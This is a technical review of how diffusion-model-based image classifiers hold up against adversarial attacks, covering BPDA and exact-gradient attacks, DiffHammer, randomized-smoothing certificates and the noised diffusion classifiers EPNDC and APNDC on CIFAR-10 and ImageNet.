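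Earlier generative classifiers did much worse under the ℓ∞ attack than the plain diffusion classifier, which got 35.94% accuracy. SBGC, which also scores each class by the likelihood a generative model assigns to the image, got 0%, as did HybViT, a network trained to classify and generate at once. JEM, which treats an ordinary classifier's scores as a generative model, got 8.20%. Modelling the whole image is evidently not enough to make a classifier robust. The plain diffusion classifier's accuracy is still only about half that of a good adversarially trained network.

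### Checks for masked gradients

Chen and colleagues checked whether the random noise in likelihood maximization, or its second derivatives, had misled their attack.

The diffusion classifier's gradients are steady, which rules out noise as the main obstacle to attacking that part. However, BPDA could still produce gradients that are consistent but wrong, because it treats likelihood maximization as if it left the image unchanged, even if the true derivative is very different.

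They also designed an attack specifically for the defence. Likelihood maximization does little to an image that already has high likelihood under the diffusion model, so their "Lagrange attack" searches for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the model's reconstruction error low. The robust diffusion classifier scored 77.54% against it, higher than under the default attack. The Lagrange attack was therefore weaker overall, possibly because it has to meet two objectives within the same small perturbation budget. It could still have succeeded on some images where the default attack failed, so accuracy would be 75.67% or less if an image had to survive both attacks to count as robust.

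The most informative check compared BPDA with exact gradients. Ignoring the limit on pixel changes, one step of likelihood maximization replaces the image $x_n$ with

$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\gamma\,\nabla \ell(x_n),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. The derivative of the new image with respect to the old one is $I-\gamma H(x_n)$, where $I$ is the identity and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$. After five steps the derivative is a product of five such factors. BPDA replaces the whole product with $I$. The approximation is good if the model's loss curves only gently, and each additional step gives it another chance to go wrong.

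The limit on pixel changes makes BPDA correct for any pixel value that ends up at the edge of the budget. Such a value equals the submitted value plus or minus $\eta$, so when the submitted value changes, it changes by the same amount. BPDA can be wrong only for pixels that stay inside the budget.

Chen and colleagues used both BPDA and exact gradients to attack a version of their classifier with one step of likelihood maximization. Its accuracy was 69.92% under BPDA and 69.53% with exact gradients, a difference of two images out of 512. If the runs are comparable, the single step had raised accuracy from 35.94% to about 70%, and exact gradients hardly reduced that gain. This is the best evidence that the robust diffusion classifier is really robust. But they recommend using five steps, and they didn't attack that version with exact gradients.

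### DiffHammer's attack on likelihood maximization

*DiffHammer*, by Wang and colleagues, mainly attacks DiffPure and GDMP, but it includes likelihood maximization, with all five steps, as a third purifier. Wang and colleagues put likelihood maximization in front of a WideResNet-70-16 instead of a diffusion classifier.

Wang and colleagues' attack addresses what they call the gradient dilemma. Suppose half of a purifier's random runs would fail if the attacker brightened a patch of the image, and the other half would fail if the attacker darkened it. The average gradient is then close to zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, although either change would have fooled half the runs. They prove this can happen when the runs form two groups whose best perturbations are far enough apart. They suggest that variety within a class may cause it. An attacker trying to turn a cat into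 a dog may do better by aiming for one breed than for all of them.

The attack runs the purifier ten times on the current image and records how each result affects the classifier. It estimates which runs would fail under the same perturbation and gives their gradients more weight. It then combines the weighted gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates them through one representative run. This shortcut, called gradient grafting, avoids differentiating through all ten runs and cuts the attack's computation by about a factor of ten.

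To compute the exact gradient for likelihood maximization, an attacker needs only the product of the matrix $H$ with a single vector. $H$ has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, but standard software can compute the product without storing the matrix, by taking the gradient of $\ell$, multiplying it by the vector and differentiating the result. Wang and colleagues used this method, known as a Hessian-vector product, both in their own attack and in ordinary PGD.

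The table shows their results for likelihood maximization followed by an ordinary network. Each figure is the percentage of correct labels, averaged over ten runs per image, so it's comparable with robust accuracy from a single run. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Imagenette, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.77 | 87.77 | 96.41 |
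| BPDA | 55.27 | 75.02 | 28.28 |
| AutoAttack | 32.56 | 74.96 | 51.41 |
| PGD with exact gradients | 17.99 | 72.91 | 55.31 |
| DiffHammer | 16.15 | 68.54 | 26.25 |

Under the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, exact gradients lowered the accuracy of likelihood maximization by 37 points, and DiffHammer's more elaborate procedure lowered it by less than two points more. On DiffPure, the same procedure lowered accuracy by ten points more than PGD did, so the gradient dilemma seems to matter much less for likelihood maximization. The missing derivative had protected likelihood maximization. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by removing the purifier's derivative from DiffHammer, which raised accuracy by 41 points for likelihood maximization, 27 for DiffPure and 30 for GDMP.

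Even Wang and colleagues' BPDA result is well below the 71.68% that Chen and colleagues reported. Some of the difference may come from a longer attack, with up to 150 iterations and ten random runs at each one. The set-ups may also differ, since Wang and colleagues describe the budget $\eta$ only as a fixed threshold. But both groups used five steps and 512 test images, and any difference in settings would need a very large effect to explain a drop from 72% to 16%.

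AutoAttack, the usual standard, was a much weaker attack than PGD here. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a similar result for other purifiers and traces it to the way AutoAttack chooses its final image. The original code accepts an image as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong once, which may happen by chance when the defence is random. Liu and colleagues changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, after which AutoAttack did about as well as PGD. Chen and colleagues' main ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results also come from AutoAttack. This fault could have raised their scores, by an amount that depends on how often the robust diffusion classifier changes its answer between runs. Likelihood maximization with an ordinary network changes its answer fairly often. Without any attack, it labelled 87.77% of images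 correctly on average, but only 74.61% correctly in all ten runs.

On Imagenette, however, BPDA was the stronger attack. It reduced accuracy to 28.28%, while PGD with exact gradients left it at 55.31%. An exact gradient gives the best direction for a very small change to the image on one run, which may not be the best direction for a larger change on later runs. A careful tester therefore has to try both attacks. An exact-gradient attack on the full robust diffusion classifier may also be no stronger than the BPDA attack that Chen and colleagues used.

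Kassis and colleagues criticize DiffHammer for keeping faulty gradients and argue that its additions can weaken attacks on purifiers. DiffHammer's gradients for DiffPure and GDMP do come from DiffAttack's method, but Wang and colleagues derived those for likelihood maximization separately. Even if these were also faulty, the error would make robust accuracy look too high, and plain PGD had already reduced it to 17.99%.

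### Defences that optimize at test time

Likelihood maximization belongs to a family of defences that solve a small optimization problem for every image they receive. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a range of these defences before the robust diffusion classifier existed. None was significantly better than a fixed classifier under careful attack. Some made the underlying classifier less robust, and all of them required extra computation. Croce and colleagues still considered the approach promising and published recommended tests for future defences.

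Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They put likelihood maximization in front of two adversarially trained networks, which alone had robust accuracies of 60.0% and 53.1%. Under DiffHammer, the combined systems scored 56.48% and 53.10%, so the added step lowered one score and left the other unchanged. Under PGD with exact gradients, they scored 69.37% and 64.37%, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that likelihood maximization improved robustness. BPDA lowered accuracy almost as much as DiffHammer on both networks.

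Likelihood maximization looks better when compared with an undefended network. With it, a network that had no adversarial training kept 68.54% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, while such networks usually score close to zero without a defense. It seems to remove much of an ℓ2 perturbation, but it removes too little of the ℓ∞ perturbation, which is larger when measured in ℓ2 length.

### The experiment nobody has published

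The two tests with exact gradients use different numbers of steps, followed by different classifiers. The next table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack for each combination.

| Likelihood maximization | Ordinary network | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One step | no published result | BPDA 69.92, exact 69.53 |
| Five steps | BPDA 55.27, exact 17.99 | BPDA 75.67, exact not published |

The number of steps might explain why exact gradients made a large difference in one test and little in the other. BPDA could be adequate for a single step but badly wrong after five. If so, the robust diffusion classifier's 75.67% is probably far too high, and its designers missed the problem because their check used only one step.

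The difference might also come from the classifier. Likelihood maximization never removes the whole perturbation, and the small part that remains can fool an ordinary network. A diffusion classifier compares reconstruction errors over many noise levels, so it may not be affected much by what remains. Wang and colleagues found likelihood maximization unreliable on its own and conjecture that most of the robust diffusion classifier's robustness comes from the diffusion classifier.

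Chen and colleagues' results partly contradict that conjecture, since the diffusion classifier alone scored only 35.94% under ℓ∞ attack. A weaker form of it could be right, in which each part makes up for a weakness in the other. Likelihood maximization might shrink a perturbation to a size that a diffusion classifier can handle and an ordinary network can't. With a single step, the combination kept nearly all of its accuracy under exact gradients, which supports this version.

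The full classifier could score below 35.94%, because an attacker may be able to do more than make likelihood maximization useless. Likelihood maximization can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so an attacker who controls the direction of those changes has in effect doubled the size of the attack.

One likely reason why outsiders have not run the test is the amount of computation it takes. *ADBM* estimates that the robust diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation to label an image as ADBM's own purifier, and an attack has to run the classifier repeatedly. Most of this computation goes into the diffusion classifier's many denoising passes, which Chen and colleagues already had to differentiate for their BPDA attack. Exact gradients would add five Hessian-vector products per attack step, which should take little computation by comparison. It would settle a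 good deal to compare BPDA, exact PGD and DiffHammer's weighting on the same images, against a defense that runs five steps of likelihood maximization followed by a diffusion classifier.

The plain diffusion classifier has no optimization step, so its scores are more trustworthy, though they too are only upper estimates.

### Tests of other classifiers built on diffusion models

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Without further training, it labelled 89.44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.17% under a one-step gradient attack and to 42.30% under 40-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255). The same PGD attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks tested to zero, and the paper describes the diffusion classifier's white-box robustness as outstanding.

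But the attacker in these tests generated the perturbations on a ResNet50, a common type of image network, and reused them on the diffusion classifier without using its gradients. Such a transfer attack is usually much weaker than one that targets the classifier itself. The perturbations lowered the classifier's accuracy by 47 points, partly because they were larger than the usual 8/255. An adaptive attack of the same size should lower it at least as much, so the 42.30% accuracy is little evidence that this version is robust.

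Another approach uses a diffusion model as a source of features, the intermediate descriptions of an image that the denoising network computes while reconstructing it. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) leaves the diffusion network unchanged and trains a small classifier on one set of these features. The paper compares features from different parts of the network and at different noise levels, and tests the classifiers under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The method needs only one pass through the diffusion network, so it takes much less computation than a diffusion classifier.

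It also lacks the feature that might make diffusion classifiers robust. The small classifier learns only to tell the classes apart, like any other discriminative classifier, and doesn't compare how well each label helps the model restore the image. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, classifiers of this type depend heavily on the random noise added at test time. Their robust accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages gradients over many draws, and it is lower than that of adversarially trained networks. Diffusion classifiers that compare reconstruction errors don't have this weakness, since their gradients are steady.

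### Comparison with adversarial training

Chen and colleagues presented the robust diffusion classifier as an advance on adversarial training because it scored 75.67% under ℓ∞ attack, while the best adversarially trained network in their comparison scored 70.90%. That lead has since shrunk or disappeared. By early 2025, the leading adversarially trained networks on RobustBench had reached between 70% and 75% under the same threat model. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, they had reached about 85%, compared with 82.03% for the robust diffusion classifier.

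These figures are also more reliable. RobustBench uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which reduces the sampling margin to less than one percentage point. The networks it lists are fixed functions with ordinary gradients, and AutoAttack works best on classifiers of this kind. The leaderboard's rules exclude the robust diffusion classifier.

The robust diffusion classifier's one clear remaining advantage is its performance against attacks it wasn't trained to resist. Under StAdv it scored 89.45%, against 2.93% for the adversarially trained network. This advantage doesn't come from likelihood maximization, since the plain diffusion classifier did even better. No other group seems to have repeated the StAdv test. An attack with a looser bound or a different kind of distortion might do more damage, as the low-frequency attack did to DiffPure.

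Diffusion models have meanwhile become useful for adversarial training. Researchers use them to generate extra training images, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* also trains the network to match a diffusion model's internal representation of each image, which is already partly robust. Using both methods together consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The trained network no longer needs the diffusion model, so it can label an image in a single pass.

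## Certified accuracy from voting over noisy copies

Chen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the plain diffusion classifier's Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Since its class probabilities can change only so fast, a small enough perturbation can't change the label, but this argument cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.39. Randomized smoothing can certify larger radii, but it needs a classifier that still recognizes images under heavy noise. The plain diffusion classifier does poorly on noisy images, so Chen and colleagues built two versions that classify them well, called noised diffusion classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the better of the two has a certified accuracy of 70.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Each certificate takes 100 million network passes or more.

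### How the vote works

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. To label an image $x$, it makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, and has $f$ label them all. The most common label wins:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

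Others had tried this before, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, were the first to prove the largest radius that the vote can justify. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same label to $x+\delta$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with an ℓ2 length below

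$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%.

The radius grows with the size of the majority and with the noise level $\sigma$. More noise also makes the images harder to recognize, which shrinks the majority, so the choice of $\sigma$ is a compromise.

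The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may be a network of any size and may be random. This matters for diffusion classifiers because they approximate the likelihood, and an attacker might exploit that approximation. If the approximation is bad, the base classifier mislabels more noisy copies and the certified radius shrinks, but any certificate obtained is still valid.

### Why a small shift cannot overturn a large majority

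The noisy copies of $x$ and those of $x+\delta$ form two overlapping clouds. With $\sigma=0.25$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 along $\delta$, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 moves the cloud by two standard deviations. The total noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of nearly 14, about 28 times that of the perturbation, but comparing these lengths understates the perturbation's effect because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to $\delta$.

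In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on how much a perturbation can change the vote. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a label's share of the vote gives a score, which a perturbation of length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ changes by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. In the worst case, the winner's score falls by this amount and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by $2\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. The label can't change until the gap closes, and solving for the perturbation length that closes it in this worst case gives the formula for $R$.

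Suppose there are two labels, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the winner gets 99% of the votes, which is a score of 2.33. A perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the score by at most one, to 1.33, which leaves the winner at least 91% of the votes. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves it at least 63%. The winner keeps its majority for any perturbation shorter than 0.58.

Cohen and colleagues base their proof on the worst possible base classifier. Of all the classifiers that would give the winning label to 99% of the noisy copies of $x$, the one that loses the most votes when the image moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. It loses exactly as many votes as the formula allows, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Real networks have more complicated boundaries, so the true safe distance may be longer than the certified one.

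The scores also explain why smoothing improves on a single Lipschitz constant. Vote shares change fastest when the vote is close and very slowly when it is nearly unanimous. The formula for $R$ has no upper limit, but a single constant has to allow for the fastest change everywhere, which according to Chen and colleagues would limit the radius to about $1.25\sigma$, or 0.31 in the example, even for a unanimous vote.

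### From a count of votes to a certificate

The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are averages over all possible noise, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. They use a first batch of 100 noisy copies to select a candidate label. They then use a second, much larger batch to count how often the base classifier returns that label, because using the same votes for both steps would bias the estimate. From the second count, a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the true $p_A$ that holds with high confidence.

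The procedure assigns all the remaining probability, $1-\underline{p_A}$, to the runner-up, which is the worst case. The formula then simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. If $\underline{p_A}$ is one half or less, the procedure abstains and the image counts as uncertified.

The number of votes limits the radius even when they all agree. If $p_A$ were below $\alpha^{1/n}$, the chance of $n$ matching votes would be less than $\alpha$. So $n$ unanimous votes let us claim $p_A\ge\alpha^{1/n}$ with an error rate of $\alpha$, but nothing stronger. The table shows the resulting limits on the radius for noise of 0.25 and an error rate of 0.1%.

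| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Using a hundred times as many votes increases the radius by only about 50%. Certifying a large radius also requires nearly all the votes to agree. With 10,000 votes and the same noise, a certificate at radius 0.25 allows up to about 1,470 votes for other labels, one at radius 0.5 allows about 180, and one at radius 0.75 allows three.

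An error rate of 0.001 means that, for any one image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of noise leads the procedure to return a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label can change. It doesn't mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. If the estimate of $p_A$ is sound, the certificate holds for every perturbation inside the radius. An adversarial example may exist there if the estimate is unsound, but not necessarily, because the theorem assumes the worst possible base classifier.

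Chen and colleagues allow the same error rate as earlier work, 0.001 per image. Over the 512 images in their CIFAR-10 test, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most about 0.5. The chance of at least one could be as high as 40%, but each would change certified accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

A certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which averages over all possible noise, but in practice the classifier decides from a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prediction procedure that abstains unless one label is clearly ahead. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the ideal classifier's label but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure often abstains.

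Certificates also help in judging attacks, because a wide gap between a classifier's robust accuracy and its certified accuracy means that the attack is weak, the certificate is conservative, or both. Cohen and colleagues had suggested attacking smoothed classifiers by raising the average loss over noisy copies, but this worked poorly. Salman and colleagues averaged the class probabilities first and attacked the loss of that average, which is closer to what the smoothed classifier computes. With one noisy copy per step, their attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128, and much of the gap proved to be due to weak attacks.

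### Why the plain diffusion classifier needs changing

A smoothed classifier is only as good as its base classifier is on noisy images. Networks trained on clean images usually do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. A diffusion model is trained on every level of noise, which should make it an ideal base. However, the plain diffusion classifier is difficult to use this way because its score is a bound on the likelihood of a clean image rather than a noisy one.

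Suppose the classifier receives an image $x_\tau$ that already contains noise of level $\sigma_\tau=0.25$. It treats this image as clean and adds more noise, say of level 0.1. The total noise level is then about 0.27, but the classifier passes 0.1 to the denoising network as the noise level. It then compares the network's output with $x_\tau$ instead of the clean original, so the random noise in $x_\tau$ counts towards the reconstruction error. Voting over the resulting labels would still produce valid certificates, but there would be few of them and their radii would be small.

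Chen and colleagues keep the diffusion model as it is and change the score. A diffusion model assigns a likelihood to noisy images as well as clean ones, so one can derive an ELBO for $\log p(x_\tau\mid y)$, the log-likelihood of the noisy image given a class. Bayes' theorem then turns these bounds into class probabilities as before.

### EPNDC

The first version, the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC), uses this ELBO directly. It covers only noise levels above the one already in the image. At each level, it adds noise to $x_\tau$ to get a noisier copy $x_{t+1}$, then makes two predictions of the image one step earlier, at the slightly lower noise level $\sigma_t$.

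The first prediction is the correct average, given both $x_\tau$ and $x_{t+1}$. All the noise is Gaussian, so this is a weighted average of the two images:

$$m_t=\frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2)\,x_\tau+(\sigma_t^2-\sigma_\tau^2)\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_\tau^2}.$$

The second prediction comes from the diffusion model, which sees only the noisier copy and a class label. It combines that copy with the network's guess at the clean image:

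$$\hat m_t(y)=\frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2)\,h_\theta(x_{t+1},\sigma_{t+1},y)+\sigma_t^2\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2}.$$

The loss for class $y$ is the weighted squared distance between the two predictions, averaged over the added noise and summed over the noise levels:

$$\log p(x_\tau\mid y)\;\ge\;-\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{T-1}w_t^{(\tau)}\,\mathbb E\Big[\big\lVert m_t-\hat m_t(y)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]+C,\qquad w_t^{(\tau)}=\frac{1}{2a_t}+\frac{1}{2b_t}.$$

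In the weight, $a_t=\sigma_t^2-\sigma_\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise added between the input and level $t$, and $b_t=\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2$ is the variance added in the next step. The label with the smallest loss gets the vote. If the input has no noise, $\sigma_\tau=0$, the terms in $x_{t+1}$ cancel, and the distance becomes a multiple of the plain diffusion classifier's reconstruction error. EPNDC therefore generalizes the plain classifier.

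The mathematically derived weights in this formula work badly. With them, EPNDC labelled 67.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a noise level of 0.25. Ignoring all noise levels below 1 raised this to 82.8%, and another choice of weights lowered it to 43.8%. The plain diffusion classifier has the same problem on clean images, where its accuracy was 44.53% with the derived weights and 94.92% with the weights from the model's training. Chen and colleagues could not find the best weights for EPNDC, either by theory or by learning them.

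### APNDC

The second version, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier or APNDC, begins by estimating the clean image. It passes $x_\tau$ through the denoising network once, without a class label. It then adds more noise to $x_\tau$, has the network restore each noisier copy under each label, and measures how far the restored images are from the first estimate:

$$L_{\mathrm{AP}}(x_\tau,y)=\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{T-1}w_t\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x_\tau,\sigma_\tau)-h_\theta(x_{t+1},\sigma_{t+1},y)\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{t+1}^3}.$$

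This is the plain diffusion classifier's loss with two changes. It uses the estimate in place of the clean image, which the classifier doesn't have, and its sum leaves out noise levels below that of the input. The name comes from the approximation that, given an estimate of the clean image, the noisy one adds no further information about the steps in between.

Chen and colleagues show that the APNDC loss also gives a lower bound on an average log-likelihood, taken over all the images that can result from adding noise of level $\sigma_\tau$ to the estimated clean image. It therefore acts like an ensemble, which averages the scores of several classifiers to get a steadier result. An ensemble of ten EPNDCs would need ten times as much computation as one, whereas APNDC needs only one extra network pass. The equivalence is loose because the derivation adds noise to the estimated clean image, while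 the classifier adds noise to $x_\tau$. This mismatch does not affect whether the certificates are valid.

A simpler method, similar to APNDC, cleans the noisy image with DiffPure and gives the result to a plain diffusion classifier. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reached a certified accuracy of 68.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, compared with 80.7% for APNDC with 100 noise levels.

### Certified accuracy

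Chen and colleagues tested 512 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They reduced the ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels because they had no diffusion model with class labels for larger images. They used 10,000 votes per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, and tried noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives their best results, all from APNDC, as percentages. Clean accuracy is that of the smoothed classifier used for each radius.

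| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet 64×64, certified | ImageNet 64×64, clean |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 82.2 | 91.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| 0.5 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 38.3 | 54.4 |
| 0.75 | 54.5 | 91.2 | 35.2 | 43.5 |
| 1.0 | 38.2 | 77.3 | 32.8 | 43.5 |

At radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the result is 5.6 points higher than that of DensePure, an earlier certified method that also uses a diffusion model. With 512 images, the 70.7% figure has a 95% margin of error of about four points.

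The clean accuracies in the table drop at the radii where there are too few votes to keep using the same classifier. With noise of 0.25, even 10,000 unanimous votes can't certify a radius above 0.80, so the CIFAR-10 result at radius 1.0 must come from a classifier that uses more noise and recognizes fewer clean images. On ImageNet, 1,000 votes at the same noise level can't certify a radius above 0.62, so the classifier changes between 0.5 and 0.75. The 91.2% clean accuracy and the 38.2% certified accuracy therefore come from two different classifiers.

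More votes would probably improve these results. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 used 100,000 votes per image. With that many, an image could be certified at radius 0.75 with up to about 100 votes (0.1%) for other labels. With 10,000 votes, the limit is only 0.03%, so some images may have missed a certificate at this radius for lack of votes.

Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up also reduces the certified radius, especially on ImageNet, where the other votes may be spread over many of the 1,000 classes. Suppose the winner has at least 45% and no other label has more than 5%. With noise of 0.25, the full formula would certify a radius of 0.19, but the simplified procedure abstains because 45% is less than half. Chen and colleagues chose the simplified procedure to match earlier studies, and they think the true certified robustness may be considerably higher. They also argue that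 the radius should be larger than the theorem gives when the base classifier's output changes gradually, but they found no formula for the increase, so their results don't include it.

EPNDC, which uses the exact bound, did worse than APNDC, which approximates it, particularly at large radii. With 100 noise levels for both classifiers, EPNDC reached 77.4% at radius 0.25 and 35.7% at 0.75, while APNDC reached 80.7% and 50.8%. At radius 0.75, EPNDC also fell behind DiffPure combined with a plain diffusion classifier, which reached 41.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute EPNDC's lower accuracy to the poor weights and the lack of averaging.

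### The cost of a certificate

Each vote requires a complete run of a diffusion classifier, which itself needs a network pass for each class at each noise level. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation in two ways, both related to methods from the 2023 papers on classification without attacks.

The first is to use the same noisy copies for every class, which lets the classifier skip most noise levels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, as few as eight levels were enough to keep the accuracy. Cutting the levels from 1,000 to 100 lowered APNDC's certified accuracy from 82.2% to 80.7% at radius 0.25 and from 54.5% to 50.8% at radius 0.75. Also reusing the same noise across different levels did not help further, because it does not steady the difference between two classes.

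The second, called sift-and-refine, is for datasets with many classes. In the sifting stage, the classifier computes the loss of every class at one noise level and drops each class whose loss exceeds the smallest by more than a set threshold. It repeats this at a few more noise levels with the remaining classes. In the refining stage, it adds up each remaining class's losses over another set of noise levels and picks the class with the smallest total. For an easy image, the first sifting step drops most classes, so easy images take less computation than hard ones.

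Such shortcuts are safer here than in an attack experiment. Skipping noise levels made the plain diffusion classifier easier to attack, but a tester using a weak attack might have missed this. With smoothing, the shortcut is part of the base classifier that casts the votes, so any harm it does shrinks both the majorities and the certified radii.

The method still requires a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues put it at a billion network passes per CIFAR-10 image with 1,000 noise levels, and 100 million with 100 levels. Their stated settings give a tenth of these figures, since 10,000 votes, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes multiply to 100 million passes. The larger figures would fit the usual 100,000 votes.

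On ImageNet, certifying one image without sift-and-refine would take about three million seconds (35 days) on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Sift-and-refine reduces this to about 100,000 seconds (28 hours). At that rate, certifying the 512 test images would take one card more than a year and a half. Cohen and colleagues used an ordinary network as the base classifier and an older card, and needed 110 seconds to certify a full-size ImageNet image with 100,000 votes, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

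Labelling an image without certifying it takes fewer votes, but the classifier is still too slow to be practical. At 100 seconds per vote, 100 votes on an ImageNet image would take nearly three hours, compared with 0.15 seconds for Cohen and colleagues' network.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required restricts real-world use and describe the benefits as "primarily theoretical". For practical applications they recommend the plain diffusion classifier over the noised versions, EPNDC and APNDC. They expect the plain classifier, which can use less noisy copies than the other two can, to be more robust, even though the radii they can prove for it are much smaller.

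## Other certified classifiers, with and without diffusion models

The proof behind randomized smoothing holds for any base classifier, so the diffusion model can denoise each noisy copy of the input and leave the classification to an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, this takes about a thousandth of the computation of the best noised diffusion classifier, and its certified accuracy is within seven percentage points of that classifier's. Other certified classifiers use no diffusion model, and some don't need a vote over noisy copies either.

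### One denoising step and an ordinary classifier

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined two existing networks, without retraining either, in a method called diffusion-denoised smoothing. To cast one vote, the method adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs a diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and has an ordinary classifier label the estimate. The votes then give a certificate in the usual way.

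The only adjustment it needs is to match the two kinds of noise. Randomized smoothing adds noise of level $\sigma$ to the image, while many diffusion models also shrink the image, by a factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ at time $t$. The two agree at the time when

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, this gives $\alpha_t=0.8$. The method multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{0.8}$ and tells the denoising network that the time is $t$.

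Carlini and colleagues found that the usual many-step denoising, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, makes sharper images than a single step but worse inputs for a classifier, because the model fills in details that were not in the original, sometimes from another class. A single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. When they tried a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise, a WideResNet's accuracy on copies with noise of 0.5 rose from 64.0% to 73.0%, but each copy needed 35 denoising passes instead of one.

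They also tested why a diffusion model makes a better denoiser than a network built for the purpose. At a noise level of 0.5, the classifier recognized 60.1% of images when the model was trained only on that level, and 72.3% when the same kind of model was trained on the full range of noise levels.

DiffPure works in much the same way but labels an image from a single run, so it has no certificate. A majority vote over many DiffPure runs could have one, since the denoiser uses only the noisy copy. GDMP could not get a certificate this way, because it uses the original input at every denoising step, and the theorem covers only base classifiers whose sole input is the noisy copy.

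### Repeated denoising and local smoothing

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) went back to many-step denoising, whose output varies randomly from run to run. It denoises each noisy copy several times with different random numbers, classifies every result, and takes the majority label as that copy's single vote, so an occasional bad run does not change the vote.

Their theory starts from the ideal denoiser described earlier, which favours outputs that are close to the input and common among natural images. Suppose $x_0$ is an image of the right class, $x_0'$ is one of a wrong class, and the distance between them is $d$. An ideal denoiser that returns the most probable clean image will prefer $x_0$ as long as the perturbation moves the input towards $x_0'$ by less than

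$$\frac d2+\frac{\sigma^2}{d}\,\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_0')} .$$

The first term is the halfway point, and the second moves the boundary further out if the right image is the more common one. Other images of the right class have their own safe regions, and together these regions may cover much more than a ball around $x_0$, since the label is still right if the denoiser returns an image of a different cat. But real denoisers are not ideal, and DensePure samples its outputs instead of taking the most probable one. Its certificates come from randomized smoothing and don't depend on this theory.

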